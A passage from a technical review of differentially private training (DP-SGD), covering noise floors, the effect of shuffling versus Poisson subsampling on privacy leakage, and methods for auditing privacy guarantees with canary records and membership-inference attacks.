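Choosing σ from the exact expression instead of the one-line formula reduces the noise by 13.0 to 20.2 per cent in the paper's main experiments, which use 100 to 500 rounds per epoch, 10 to 40 epochs and λ = 0.10. With 100 rounds per epoch and 10 epochs, for example, the one-line formula gives σ = 1.74, but 1.43 is enough.

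Part of this gap arises because the formula uses the standard deviation of Λ − 1 in place of its average distance from the mean. When E is small compared with M, Λ − 1 is close to normal, so its average distance from the mean is about √(2/π), or 0.80, times its standard deviation. The formula therefore overstates the advantage by about 25 per cent.

No accountant that uses only M, E and σ can certify less noise, because its guarantee must also cover a run built to leak the adversary's full view. Ertan and van Dijk build that run from a model with a separate parameter for each of the M·E updates, and a loss whose gradient has length C for the target record and zero for every other record. At each update, the optimiser stores the noisy sum, divided by σC, in that update's parameter. The final model therefore contains every number in the adversary's view. An accountant would need more information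 about the run to certify a smaller σ, for instance that it uses an ordinary optimiser.

Existing accountants were close to this limit. One that Feldman and Shenfeld published in 2026 certified noise only 0.24 to 0.52 per cent above the exact value. Its search took 5.5 hours to 10 days, while the exact method found σ in about ten seconds and certified it in one to eleven minutes. A faster mode of the same accountant finished in 5 to 11 minutes but required up to 4 per cent more noise. The exact calculation therefore mainly saves time, since models trained with the exact σ and with the accountant's σ had average accuracies within 0.06 percentage points of each other.

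### More epochs need more rounds

Another estimate of the attack accuracy is Φ(μ/2), where μ = √(E(e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M). This limiting formula for μ becomes exact as M and E grow in proportion with σ fixed. For σ = 1, M = 1,000 rounds and E = 100 epochs, μ is 0.41 and the estimate is 58.2 per cent, compared with the guaranteed maximum of 60.8 per cent.

Van Dijk and Ertan had already proved that leakage disappears at fixed σ if E/M tends to zero, and a simple attack shows that this condition is also necessary. The attacker adds up all M·E numbers. The record raises one number per epoch, which shifts the sum by E/σ, while the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of √(EM). The attacker can therefore be right at least Φ(√(E/M)/(2σ)) of the time, which is 56.3 per cent in the example. This figure stays the same if E and M grow in proportion.

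The next table gives the exact σ that keeps attack accuracy at or below 55 per cent, alongside the noise floor for the same number of rounds.

| Rounds per epoch | Noise floor | 1 epoch | 10 epochs | 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 1.43 | 4.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 1.43 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.71 |

For a single epoch, the sufficient noise is 1.5 to 2 times the floor, and this ratio shrinks as the number of rounds grows. For 100 epochs, the sufficient noise is 3 to 12 times the floor. At a fixed batch size, a larger dataset means more rounds per epoch, so a given number of epochs requires less noise.

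### Accuracy at the noise floor

In a January 2026 paper, Ertan and van Dijk measured the accuracy lost to noise by training image and text classifiers with σ set exactly to the floor. They searched for the best optimiser settings without noise, separately for runs of 1, 10 and 25 epochs, and kept those settings for the noisy runs. They chose the clipping norm C with the noise on. All the text models started from random parameters, without pretraining.

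The table shows test accuracy with shuffled batches for ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, and for a 136-million-parameter language model on AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories. Accuracy with Poisson subsampling was within three points of these values whenever the training included noise.

| Task | Batch size | Epochs | No clipping or noise | DP-SGD at the floor |
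|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 10 | 80.1% | 40.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 25 | 82.2% | 43.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 10 | 70.5% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 25 | 79.5% | 61.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 10 | 45.9% | 38.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 25 | 54.5% | 48.3% |
| AG News | 128 | 10 | 90.7% | 53.9% |
| AG News | 128 | 25 | 91.4% | 82.6% |
| AG News | 512 | 10 | 89.1% | 84.1% |
| AG News | 512 | 25 | 90.2% | 82.7% |

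With batches of 128, private training roughly halves accuracy on CIFAR-10 but provides very little worst-case privacy. After 10 epochs, ε is already at least 103.7 by the privacy accountants' lower bound.

Batch size affects accuracy more than σ does. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 raises the floor on σ from 0.29 to 0.33, yet the private model's accuracy after 25 epochs rises by 18.5 points. The larger batch makes the noise in the averaged gradient 3.5 times smaller relative to C. With batches of 4,096, the gap between private and ordinary training is only 6 to 8 points, but ordinary training also does badly at that size because 10 epochs contain just 120 updates.

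### Did the experiments overstate the cost?

Optimiser settings that work well without noise may work badly with it, and the AG News results suggest that this happened. With batches of 128, the private model reached 74.7 per cent accuracy after one epoch, 53.9 after 10 and 82.6 after 25. Poisson subsampling produced the same dip. Ten epochs should not do worse than one, since a well-tuned run could stop making large changes after the first epoch. Some of the lost accuracy therefore comes from the choice of settings, and better tuning could recover it.

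The ordinary runs also used neither clipping nor noise, so without a run that only clips, we can't tell how much of the drop the noise caused. Ertan and van Dijk conclude that the floor sets a limit on accuracy that more training cannot raise. Their results support this only weakly, because the private model improved between 10 and 25 epochs in four of the five combinations of task and batch size above, by 28.7 points in one case. For the smallest text model, they report that the gap closed at the largest training budget.

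The October experiments are a useful check because Ertan and van Dijk tuned the learning rate and clipping norm with noise, using images and texts they treated as public. They also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With σ = 0.83, the model reached 39.4 per cent accuracy after 10 epochs of 500 rounds each. The January run of the same length reached 40.4 per cent with σ = 0.29 and larger batches. The October run was only one point less accurate, although its noise multiplier was nearly three times as large and its averaged gradient had about four times as much noise relative to C. At δ = 10⁻⁵, ε was about 1 in the October run and above 100 in the January one. The comparison is rough because the set-ups differ in other ways too, but it strongly suggests that the January results understate the accuracy a model can reach at the floor.

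Even with better tuning, private training from scratch still gave poor accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best October setting averaged 43.0 per cent, after 40 epochs of 500 rounds each with σ = 1.31.

### Pretraining, large batches and long runs

Pretraining helps far more than tuning. In October, Ertan and van Dijk also fine-tuned all 125 million parameters of RoBERTa-base, a language model already trained on public text. They used 20 epochs of 45,000 records, with σ between 1.03 and 1.91 and ε about 0.95 at δ = 10⁻⁵. These models reached 89.6 to 90.6 per cent accuracy on AG News. The January model, trained from scratch on all 120,000 articles, reached 82.6 per cent with much less noise and 91.4 per cent without noise. On SST-2, which involves classifying film-review sentences as positive or negative, the fine-tuned models' accuracy averaged 87.5 per cent. In 2022, Li and colleagues reported 86.1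 per cent for the same model with a weaker guarantee (ε = 3).

These guarantees cover only the records used for fine-tuning. They don't protect anyone whose writing was in RoBERTa's original training text, so pretraining avoids the accuracy loss without sacrificing privacy only if that text really was public.

A model's accuracy loss also depends on how strictly the policy limits attacks. The next table shows the October results at four limits, all using the exact σ. The CIFAR-10 model is a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. The CIFAR-100 model, which sorts images into 100 classes, is a single private layer on top of a network pretrained on public images.

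| Maximum attack accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 18.0% | 8.6% |
| 52.5% | 35.8% | 46.6% |
| 55% | 39.9% | 56.0% |
| 60% | 42.5% | 59.7% |

The difference is small between 55 and 60 per cent. At 50.5 per cent, the guarantee in van Dijk and Ertan's theorem, both models learn little, since random guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 1 per cent on CIFAR-100. The researchers chose the training settings at the loosest of the four limits, so retuning might improve the strictest row. Still, a guarantee that keeps an attacker this close to random guessing seems realistic only with far more data than these tasks have. Van Dijk and Ertan estimate 11.4 million records for σ = 1, but they derive this from the overly cautious requirement of 1.14 million rounds and from batches of only ten records. Such batches would leave noise of 0.1·C on every parameter of the averaged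 gradient, over 40 times as much as in the January runs with batches of 128.

Large batches and long runs can also raise accuracy without pretraining. In 2022, De and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to 81.4 per cent accuracy, almost twice the best October result, in about 660 passes over the data. Their noise multiplier of 9.4 was 32 times the January value, which was used with batches of 128. But their batches held about 16,500 images, so the noise in the averaged gradient was only a quarter as large, relative to C.

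That accuracy came with a weaker privacy guarantee. At the run's μ of 1.57, a worst-case attacker can be right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent in the October runs. The limiting formula gives the same μ from E/M ≈ 220 and σ = 9.4. It also shows why the run needed so much noise. Large batches leave few rounds per epoch in which to hide a record, and every extra epoch gives the attacker more evidence.

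### How far does the floor bind?

The floor rarely determines how much noise a run with a strong guarantee needs. The RoBERTa models used between 3.6 and 5.8 times the floor for their number of rounds, and De and colleagues used about 14 times. A developer who adds that much noise to protect records over 20 or 600 epochs already meets the floor.

The noise needed to limit attacks comes closest to the floor when training makes a single pass over a very large dataset. With 100,000 rounds and one epoch, a σ of 0.30 keeps attack accuracy at or below 55 per cent, and the floor is 0.21. A developer would then have little room to reduce the noise further, and could not truthfully claim strong worst-case privacy at σ = 0.2.

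The RoBERTa results also contradict the broad claim that DP-SGD cannot combine strong privacy with high utility, at least for models that start from public pretraining. The claim still fits the evidence for image models trained from scratch on tens of thousands of records. At ε of about 1, the best of these CIFAR-10 models reaches 43 per cent accuracy, and the model with 81 per cent accuracy loses most of the privacy that the extra noise was meant to provide.

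## How does the way batches are drawn change the leakage?

The noise levels that keep attack accuracy below 55 per cent apply to training programs that put each record in one random round per epoch. Most training programs form their batches differently. In one example below, changing the batching method raises ε from less than 2 to almost 11 with the same noise and number of rounds.

### Three ways to form batches

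Poisson subsampling includes each record in each of an epoch's M rounds with probability 1/M. Shuffling puts the records in random order and cuts the list into M equal batches. Random allocation, also known as balls-and-bins sampling, independently assigns each record to one random round. Batch sizes therefore vary under Poisson subsampling and random allocation, but not under shuffling. Some shuffling programs draw a new order every epoch, while others keep the first one throughout training.

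All three methods hide when the program used a record, and this extra protection is known as privacy amplification. Take a round that certainly uses the record and satisfies differential privacy with some ε. If the round uses the record only with probability p, then with probability 1 − p its output has the same distribution as if the record were absent. The likelihood ratio can therefore reach only 1 − p + p·e^ε, and the guarantee improves to

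ε′ = ln(1 + p(e^ε − 1))

With p = 0.01, an ε of 1 falls to 0.017, but an ε of 10 falls only to 5.4. Amplification multiplies a small ε by roughly p but only subtracts ln(1/p) from a large one, so it helps most when the noise is already high.

Processing the records in a fixed, publicly known order gives no amplification, because the adversary knows which number to look at in each epoch. E epochs together are exactly (√E/σ)-GDP. Chua and colleagues prove that shuffling never leaks more than a fixed order, but how much less it leaks is harder to establish.

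### Shuffled batches, Poisson accounting

In 2016, Abadi and colleagues shuffled the data for efficiency but assumed independent sampling to simplify the analysis. Many later projects did the same, a practice that Ponomareva and colleagues call common but inaccurate. Modi and colleagues noted in August 2026 that many large-scale implementations still favour shuffling.

The mismatch between shuffling in training and Poisson subsampling in the privacy analysis has practical causes. Poisson subsampling needs fast access to arbitrary records, which is slow when the dataset does not fit in memory. Its batch sizes also vary, which causes trouble for software and chips designed for inputs of a fixed shape. Shuffling avoids these problems but is harder to analyse because its batches depend on one another. For example, a record in the third batch cannot also be in the fourth during the same pass over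 the data.

Chua and colleagues quantified the difference in 2024. The table shows ε for one epoch of 10,000 rounds at δ = 10⁻⁶. The fixed-order value for σ = 1.3 comes from the exact Gaussian formula.

| Noise multiplier σ | Fixed order | Shuffling | Poisson subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.997 | above 10.994 | below 1.96 |
| 1.3 | 3.6 | above 0.26 | below 0.031 |

At σ = 0.5, shuffling is practically no better than a fixed order. At σ = 0.4, a Poisson accountant gives ε = 4 with a δ of about 10⁻⁵, which many developers would accept. With shuffled batches and the same noise, δ at ε = 4 is at least 0.226.

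### How the other records reveal the round

Chua and colleagues derived these lower bounds from a dataset they built for the purpose. Measured in units of C, the target's gradient is 1 and every other record's gradient is −1. The gradients in a batch of b other records therefore add up to −b. The batch assigned to the target has only b − 1 other records, so its gradients add up to −b + 2 if the target is real and −b + 1 if a ghost record takes its place.

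After adding b to every sum, the adversary sees M noisy numbers. All are centred on 0 except the one from the target's round, which is centred on 2 if the record is present and on 1 if it is absent. The target's round therefore stands out in both cases. If the other gradients could be longer than C, the adversary could find the round with certainty and shuffling would give no protection.

Even at the permitted length, this clue removes nearly all the amplification for an attacker who wants very few false positives. Dividing by σ = 0.5 puts the ghost's number at 2 and the real record's at 4. With a threshold of 8.6, the attacker detects about two members in a million. The ghost's round causes a false positive about twice in 100 billion epochs, and the other 9,999 rounds together cause one about 500 times less often. The attacker therefore does as well as someone who knew the round in advance.

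Under Poisson subsampling, the presence of one record in a batch doesn't affect which others are drawn with it. Any of the 10,000 rounds can then cause the same kind of false positive. Putting the fixed-order ε of 10.997 and p = 1/10,000 into the amplification formula gives ε = 1.94, close to the accountant's 1.96. The formula describes a single round, but it works here because most of the evidence comes from one strongly raised number. At σ = 1.3, where weak evidence from many rounds adds up, the formula greatly underestimates ε.

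Chua and colleagues conjecture that their dataset is the worst case for shuffling, but have not proved it. The missing proof makes little difference at σ = 0.5, where the lower bound is almost equal to the upper limit proved for fixed-order batches. At σ = 1.3, the true value could be anywhere between 0.26 and 3.6.

### Several epochs

*Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extended the first analysis from a single epoch to longer runs. If the program keeps the same order, the record is in the same position in every epoch. The adversary can then average each position's numbers over all E epochs, which divides the noise by √E. Four epochs at σ = 1 therefore leak at least as much as one epoch at σ = 0.5. With 10,000 rounds per epoch, ε is again above 10.99 at δ = 10⁻⁶, while Poisson subsampling gives about 0.1.

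Using a new order in each epoch prevents this averaging. To analyze that case, the researchers recorded only which of many narrow intervals contained the largest number in each epoch. This reduces an epoch to a short list of probabilities, which an ordinary privacy accountant can combine. Discarding information cannot strengthen an attack, so the result is still a valid lower bound on the leakage.

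They also tested whether the sampler affects accuracy, using about 46 million records of online ads and a model that predicts clicks. At the same σ, private models performed about equally well with shuffled and Poisson batches. When they instead set σ to reach ε = 5 at δ = 2.7 × 10⁻⁸, Poisson subsampling gave better models, even though the comparison favoured shuffling. The σ for shuffling came from a lower bound, and a valid guarantee might need more noise.

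Poisson subsampling can be run at large scale by capping the batch size. The program pads batches below the cap with zero-weight dummy records and drops random records from batches above it. Over T rounds, the cap increases δ by at most T·(1 + e^ε) times the probability that a batch exceeds the cap. For one epoch with an average batch size of 65,536 records, a cap about 4 per cent above the average makes this increase negligible.

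The advantage reverses at large ε, where Poisson subsampling needs more noise than the lower bound for shuffling. An ε computed by assuming Poisson subsampling is therefore not consistently too low or too high for a run that used shuffling.

### Measuring the gap

In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, presented in February 2026, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues attacked shuffled DP-SGD and converted the attack's error rates into lower bounds on ε with 95 per cent confidence. They first attacked noisy sums from the dataset described above, without training a model. For each epoch, their attack computes the exact likelihood ratio by averaging over every round that could contain the target. It then multiplies the ratios from different epochs.

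For one epoch of 100 rounds at δ = 10⁻⁵, the attack on shuffled batches showed an ε of at least 8.96 at σ = 0.5, 4.01 at σ = 1 and 1.44 at σ = 1.5. The corresponding ε values for Poisson sampling are 6.49, 0.73 and 0.30. With enough simulated runs, the measurements reached the theoretical lower bounds for shuffling but did not exceed them, which is consistent with the conjecture about the worst-case dataset.

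The researchers then simulated 101 combinations of noise, rounds and epochs from two 2022 papers, by De and colleagues on images and by Li and colleagues on language. De and colleagues state that they shuffled their data. Li and colleagues do not mention it, but their code uses a standard data loader that shuffles. About two thirds of the settings showed a substantial gap. These are some of the largest for each task:

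| Task | σ | Rounds per epoch | Epochs | Reported ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.73 | 781 | 50 | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.79 | 117 | 10 | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| Places-365 (photographs) | 1.00 | 440 | 509 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 3.00 | 11 | 168 | 6.24 | 6.39 |

The last column describes the worst-case dataset at the published settings, not attacks on the published models. Its values may also be too low, because with ten million simulated runs, even an attack that never made a mistake could not establish an ε above about 15, and two of the results are close to that limit.

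The gap nearly disappears in the CIFAR-10 row because the noise is high and there are few rounds, so the adversary can't locate the target's round under any of the samplers. Its best strategy is to add up all the numbers, and the total doesn't depend on the order of the records. The μ of 1.57 that Gomez and colleagues computed for another of De and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers also assumes Poisson subsampling, but shuffling would probably change it little because σ = 9.4 and there are three rounds per epoch.

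### Attacks on shuffled training runs

Annamalai and colleagues next attacked the training of small neural networks on 10,000 clothing images or 10,000 shopping records. Each run lasted one epoch with batches of 100, and most estimates required a million runs. They compared three attackers. All three see every noisy update and choose the target's gradient, and the weakest can do nothing else. The second also changes one record's gradient in each of the other batches to point in the opposite direction from the target's. The strongest does the same and also sets all the remaining gradients to zero.

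For the clothing images, the results were:

| Reported (Poisson) ε | One opposing gradient per batch | All gradients controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.46 | 4.06 |
| 2 | 4.66 | 5.18 |
| 4 | 5.78 | 6.43 |

The leakage measured with the weakest attacker never exceeded the reported ε. The excess leakage in these experiments therefore depended on opposing gradients that mark the target's round. Ordinary records may rarely produce such gradients, but the formal guarantee has to cover datasets in which they do.

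With batches of 1,000, the attacker who controlled one opposing gradient per batch found only small gaps. The researchers attribute this mainly to interference from the other records' natural gradients, and expect many more runs to expose more leakage.

Training leaks more when the data are not fully shuffled. Some data loaders shuffle only within a buffer that holds part of the dataset. At a reported ε of 0.1, the measured ε for the shopping records was 0.09 with full shuffling, 0.29 when the program shuffled only within blocks of 1,000 records, and about 0.9 with blocks of 100, which here meant that no records moved between batches. Other programs form the batches first and then shuffle their order, which keeps neighbouring records together. This raised the measured ε to 1.00. Annamalai and colleagues found this second mistake in about 290 public code files, compared with 10,800 that used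 the correct order. Those files were for ordinary training, so these counts don't measure how often private training makes the same mistake.

### The noise floor, by sampler

The noise floor from Ertan and van Dijk's theorem gives a useful comparison, because several different values of ε describe the same setting. For CIFAR-10 with 390 rounds, σ is 0.29 and δ is 1/50,000. After one epoch:

| Source of the value | ε |
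|---|---|
| Theorem's bound on separation | at least 0.95 |
| Random allocation | about 13.5 |
| Shuffling | 19.5 |
| Poisson subsampling | above 20 |

The theorem's value is so low because separation describes the middle of the trade-off curve, while the other values describe the corner where false positives are extremely rare.

Fixed batch sizes account for the difference between an ε of 13.5 under random allocation and 19.5 under shuffling. On the worst-case dataset for shuffling, the ghost raises its round's number by 3.45, and the real record raises its round's number by 6.91. A threshold of 10.9 then detects as many members as a threshold of 7.4 does under random allocation. False alarms are 390 times rarer because only the ghost's round is likely to cause one, which adds ln 390, or about 6, to ε.

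Poisson subsampling has the highest ε at δ = 1/50,000, although its best attack accuracy is lower than that of the other two samplers because some epochs never use the record. In 8 per cent of epochs, it uses the record at least three times, and the attacker can combine the evidence from those uses. These epochs have a large effect on ε because they are far more common than δ.

The shuffled value rises to at least 219.2 after 25 epochs. This result does not depend on the conjecture about the worst-case dataset, because the fixed-order upper bound is almost the same. A larger dataset doesn't help at the floor. For ImageNet-21k, which has 14 million images, Ertan and van Dijk report an ε of at least 28.8 after one epoch with batches of 4,096.

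### Why less randomness can protect better

*Less Random, More Private* (Dong and Özgür, 2026) shows that Poisson subsampling does not hide a record best when the noise is low, even though it is the most random of the three methods. The paper compares samplers that treat records independently and use each record k times on average over T rounds. It excludes shuffling, whose equal batch sizes mean that records are not sampled independently.

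Let x be the pattern of rounds that use the record, K the number of those rounds, and P(x) the probability that the sampler chooses this pattern. As σ approaches zero, the privacy loss with the record present is approximately

L ≈ K/(2σ²) + √K·w/σ + ln P(x)

where w is a standard normal draw. The first term grows fastest as the noise shrinks. Its average is the same for every sampler in the comparison, but under Poisson subsampling K varies, and runs with many uses produce the large losses that determine ε. Fixing K at k removes this variation.

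The last term lowers the loss when the choice of rounds is more random. Among samplers that use an example exactly k times, the best one makes every choice of k rounds equally likely, because each pattern then has the lowest possible probability. Dong and Özgür call this balanced iteration subsampling. For ten uses in 3,900 rounds, it allows about 2,700 times as many patterns as picking one round in each of ten epochs, which reduces the loss by about 8 in the low-noise limit.

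In the high-noise limit, leakage depends to leading order only on the average probability that an example is used in each round. Balanced and Poisson subsampling both spread an example's uses evenly across rounds, so they protect equally well in this limit.

The low-noise argument requires 1/(2σ²) to be much larger than ln M, because each extra use under Poisson subsampling also lowers ln P(x) by about ln M. The two quantities are equal at the noise floor, so the argument strictly applies only well below it, where little worst-case privacy remains. The case for using balanced subsampling at practical noise levels therefore depends on numerical comparisons. In more than 60 training configurations, balanced subsampling did better than Poisson subsampling at low noise and needed up to 9.6 per cent less noise for the same guarantee.

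These comparisons needed a new accountant because the likelihood ratio averages over every possible pattern of uses, and ten uses in 3,900 rounds allow about 10²⁹ patterns. Dong and Özgür found a recursion that computes the same average in a number of steps proportional to T·k, here 39,000. Their program simulates many outputs and estimates δ from the ratios. The δ in the final guarantee includes the small chance that this estimate is wrong.

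### Matching the code to the accountant

A developer can report a Poisson ε only if the program samples each record independently in every round. The data loader needs checking because common libraries shuffle or read in order by default. The program should also divide the noisy sum by the expected batch size, because the actual size varies with the records drawn and can reveal whether the target was among them.

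Random allocation needs its own privacy accountant, and several now exist. Programs that use it still have to handle batches of varying size, but every record contributes once per epoch. Annamalai and colleagues recommend avoiding shuffling until someone proves tighter guarantees for it, and suggest using samplers like random allocation instead.

The fixed-order formula μ = √E/σ gives a valid guarantee at any noise level for a run that has already used shuffled batches. It also covers loaders that shuffle only within a buffer, as long as every record enters at most one batch per epoch. However, the guarantee is much weaker. For the MNLI settings above, with σ = 0.73 and 50 epochs, the formula gives an ε of about 87 at δ = 10⁻⁵, compared with the reported 3 and the measured lower bound of 12.73.

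## Do actual attacks reach the worst-case bound?

Audits, such as the attacks on shuffled training, convert an attacker's error rates into a lower bound on ε. This lower bound comes close to the proven ε when the attacker inserts gradients directly into training and sees every update. It is usually far lower when the attacker can only plant a record and look at the finished model, either because ordinary training leaks much less than the proven ε allows or because the attacks are weak.

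### From error rates to ε

Rearranging the (ε, δ) limit on an attack's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) gives the lower bound

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

Swapping the two datasets gives a similar inequality for the answer "not used", and the auditor keeps the larger result.

The auditor estimates the two rates, usually by training many models with a canary and many without it. Suppose there are 200 of each, and the attack outputs "used" for 100 of the models trained with the canary and 2 of the others. The observed TPR is 50 per cent and the observed FPR is 1 per cent, which suggests an ε of ln 50, or about 3.9. But getting only two false positives in 200 could be luck. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to calculate confidence limits for a proportion, gives an upper limit of 3.6 per cent for the FPR and a lower limit of 42.9 per cent for the TPR. Each limit has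 at most a 2.5 per cent chance of being wrong, so with 95 per cent confidence, ε is at least ln(0.429/0.036), or about 2.5.

The number of trials limits the ε an auditor can certify with any attack. Even if the attack had made no mistakes on these 400 models, the true FPR could be as high as 1.8 per cent, so the auditor could claim only ε ≥ 4.0. With k models of each kind, the largest ε the auditor can certify is about ln(k/3.7). Certifying an ε of 8 takes a perfect attack and about 11,000 models of each kind. Certifying the ε of 19.5 at the noise floor would take about a billion models of each kind.

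Rare detections are especially hard to turn into a certified lower bound on ε. Modi and colleagues show that 11 correct detections and one false positive give an estimated ε of 2.4, but no certified bound above zero, however many models the auditor trained. With counts this small, the confidence intervals for the true and false positive rates overlap.

### Two statistical shortcuts

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, avoided most of this cost by assuming a shape for the trade-off curve. If the curve is Gaussian, any one point on it determines μ:

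μ = Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR)

The confidence limits in the example give a μ of at least 1.62, which corresponds to ε = 7.8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Without the assumption, the same 400 models support a lower bound on ε of only 2.5. The assumption lets the auditor use common events to infer the rare ones that determine ε at a small δ, which the auditor never observes.

This inference depends on the assumption that the curve is Gaussian. Many DP-SGD runs have nearly Gaussian curves when the attacker sees every update, but Modi and colleagues give two simple cases where the curve is not Gaussian. In the first, a noisy step uses the record only half the time, so the likelihood ratio never falls below one half, whereas a Gaussian curve requires ratios arbitrarily close to zero. In the second, a hidden earlier step decides whether the published step uses the record, which causes the same problem. For audits of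 finished models, the Gaussian calculation is therefore a heuristic.

Another shortcut is to try many thresholds on the same models and report the largest resulting ε. The confidence limits may be valid for each threshold alone, but the largest of many estimates is more likely to be too high by chance. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) found this practice in several well-known audits. In its re-analysis, the uncorrected lower bounds exceeded the proven upper bound up to four times as often as the stated confidence level allows. Valid methods gave bounds 5 to 93 per cent smaller. The error had gone unnoticed because most audits fall so far below the proven ε that even an inflated result looks plausible. Auditors can avoid the error by choosing the threshold on one set of models and testing it on another, or by widening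 the confidence limits to account for the number of thresholds tried.

The two shortcuts together can make a large difference. Modi and colleagues trained 400 small image networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a proven ε of 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Half of the networks had a blank image in their training data. The same networks gave these lower bounds:

| Calculation | Measured ε |
|---|---|
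| Gaussian curve, best threshold on the same models | 3.71 |
| Gaussian curve, threshold chosen on a separate half | 1.58 |
| Error rates only, best threshold on the same models | 1.07 |
| Error rates only, threshold chosen on a separate half | 0.18 |

Only the last row gives a formally valid lower bound. Published audits often use the method in the first row. Modi and colleagues also use it for their main results because they want to test their defence against the highest available estimate.

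### Planted gradients, with every update visible

The strongest audits let the attacker choose the canary's gradient directly. The 2021 audit by Nasr, Song and colleagues nearly matched the proven ε when it compared models trained on a single record with models trained on none. It took thousands of training runs and did not show whether the bound was tight only for such an artificial dataset.

The 2023 audit by Nasr and colleagues kept ordinary training data and inserted a chosen gradient into the batches at the usual sampling rate. The measured ε again nearly matched the proven one, and the audit needed only two training runs because each update provided new evidence. Modi and colleagues list both audits among those that came within about 30 per cent of the proven ε. Nasr and colleagues found values close to the bound on several datasets. Lu and colleagues had earlier suggested that leakage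 depends on the dataset, but Nasr and colleagues attributed the earlier differences mainly to weaker attacks.

In 2023, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski introduced an auditing method that needs only one training run. The auditor randomly includes or excludes each of many canaries, then guesses which ones were used in training, so one run provides thousands of guesses. Mahloujifar and colleagues later improved the analysis by using whole trade-off curves, but both methods reduce each canary's score to a yes-or-no guess.

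*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the canaries' scores directly. Each canary is a gradient of full length C that affects only one model parameter. Its score is the sum of the noisy gradients for that parameter over all T steps, divided by √T. If the canary is absent, the score is just noise. If each step includes the canary with probability q, the average score rises by √T·qC. The auditor fits one normal distribution to the scores of absent canaries and another to those of present ones, then reports the smallest ε given by any pair of distributions that fits the scores at 95 per cent confidence.

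The main test used a WideResNet-16-4, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 canaries, 2,500 steps, q = 0.082 and σ = 2.62. At these settings, a present canary's score is on average 1.56 standard deviations higher than an absent one's. The proven ε was 8 and the measured ε was 6.65. Across all the privacy levels tested, the method recovered 63 to 84 per cent of the proven ε. The researchers also introduced three deliberate errors into the training code, each of which raised the true ε well above the claimed 8:

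| Training code | True ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for a clipping norm of C/2 | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many steps as planned | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Twice the planned sampling rate | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

A measured value above 8 reveals an error. The new method caught all three errors, Mahloujifar and colleagues' method caught two, and the original method caught none.

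The improvement depends on the scores being close to normally distributed and on ordinary records adding almost nothing to the canary's parameter. Agrawal and colleagues checked the second condition by comparing scores from real training with scores from simulations that contained no other records. They found no visible difference outside the extreme tails.

That check also shows that the network and its data matter little in this audit, because the canary keeps its full length in every step that includes it, whatever the model has learned. The result is strong evidence that the noise and sampling leak about as much as the accountant calculates, but it doesn't show that any real photograph would be as exposed.

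### Planted records and finished models

An attacker who can only add a record has much less control, because the record's gradient changes as the model learns. An attacker who sees only the finished model also has to separate the record's effect from the noise and randomness of the whole run.

Ertan and van Dijk tested such an attacker in their October 2026 paper. They trained 150 pairs of ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10. The models in each pair differed only in whether their training data included one picture of a cat labelled "deer". Training used random allocation, with 100 rounds per epoch, 10 epochs and σ = 1.74. At this noise level, their exact calculation caps attack accuracy at 53.9 per cent, and the simpler formula caps it at 55 per cent.

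The attack measured how strongly the finished model preferred the wrong label, and identified membership correctly 51.3 per cent of the time, with a standard error of 0.7 points. The researchers fixed the score and threshold in advance using separate models, so the result is free of selection bias. A second attack, with a ClipBKD canary, reached 51.0 per cent. ClipBKD constructs an image along the direction in which the training data vary least, so that it stands out.

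Adding the mislabelled cat changed the attacker's score by 1/62 of the score's standard deviation between runs. If the scores were normally distributed, a shift that small would allow an accuracy of about 50.3 per cent. The upper confidence limit for the first attack is 53.4 per cent, so this attack probably falls short of the theoretical maximum, though a better attack on the same models is still possible.

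For a simple linear model, the researchers could calculate the best attack on the finished model. They chose a loss for which the target's clipped gradient is always the same vector of length C, and gave the other twelve records gradients of zero. The finished model is then the sum of the target's contributions and the noise, so the best attack on it is equivalent to adding up all M·E of the worst-case adversary's numbers. Its accuracy is Φ(√(E/M)/(2σ)), the same as for the simple attack on random allocation.

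With 128 rounds per epoch and 125 epochs, the attacks gave these results:

| σ | Limit from the formula | Exact limit | Best attack on this model | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.04 | 55.0% | 53.9% | 53.9% | 53.3% |
| 3.99 | 56.4% | 55.0% | 54.9% | 55.2% |
| 1.56 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 62.4% | 61.3% |

All measured values are within one standard error of the best possible attack on this model. A finished model can therefore leak almost as much as the full list of updates, but this one was built to preserve the target's signal. The result for this linear model does not predict the leakage of a ResNet-18.

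The audits by Modi and colleagues also used only finished models, but with less noise relative to the length of training. They trained small convolutional networks for 100 epochs with Poisson subsampling and a proven ε of 10. These values use both statistical shortcuts, so they are more likely to be too high than formally valid bounds would be:

| Planted record | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
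| Slightly altered image, designed to fool the model | 3.03 | 1.14 |
| Image with a random wrong label | 2.45 | 0.47 |
| ClipBKD image | 3.46 | 2.93 |

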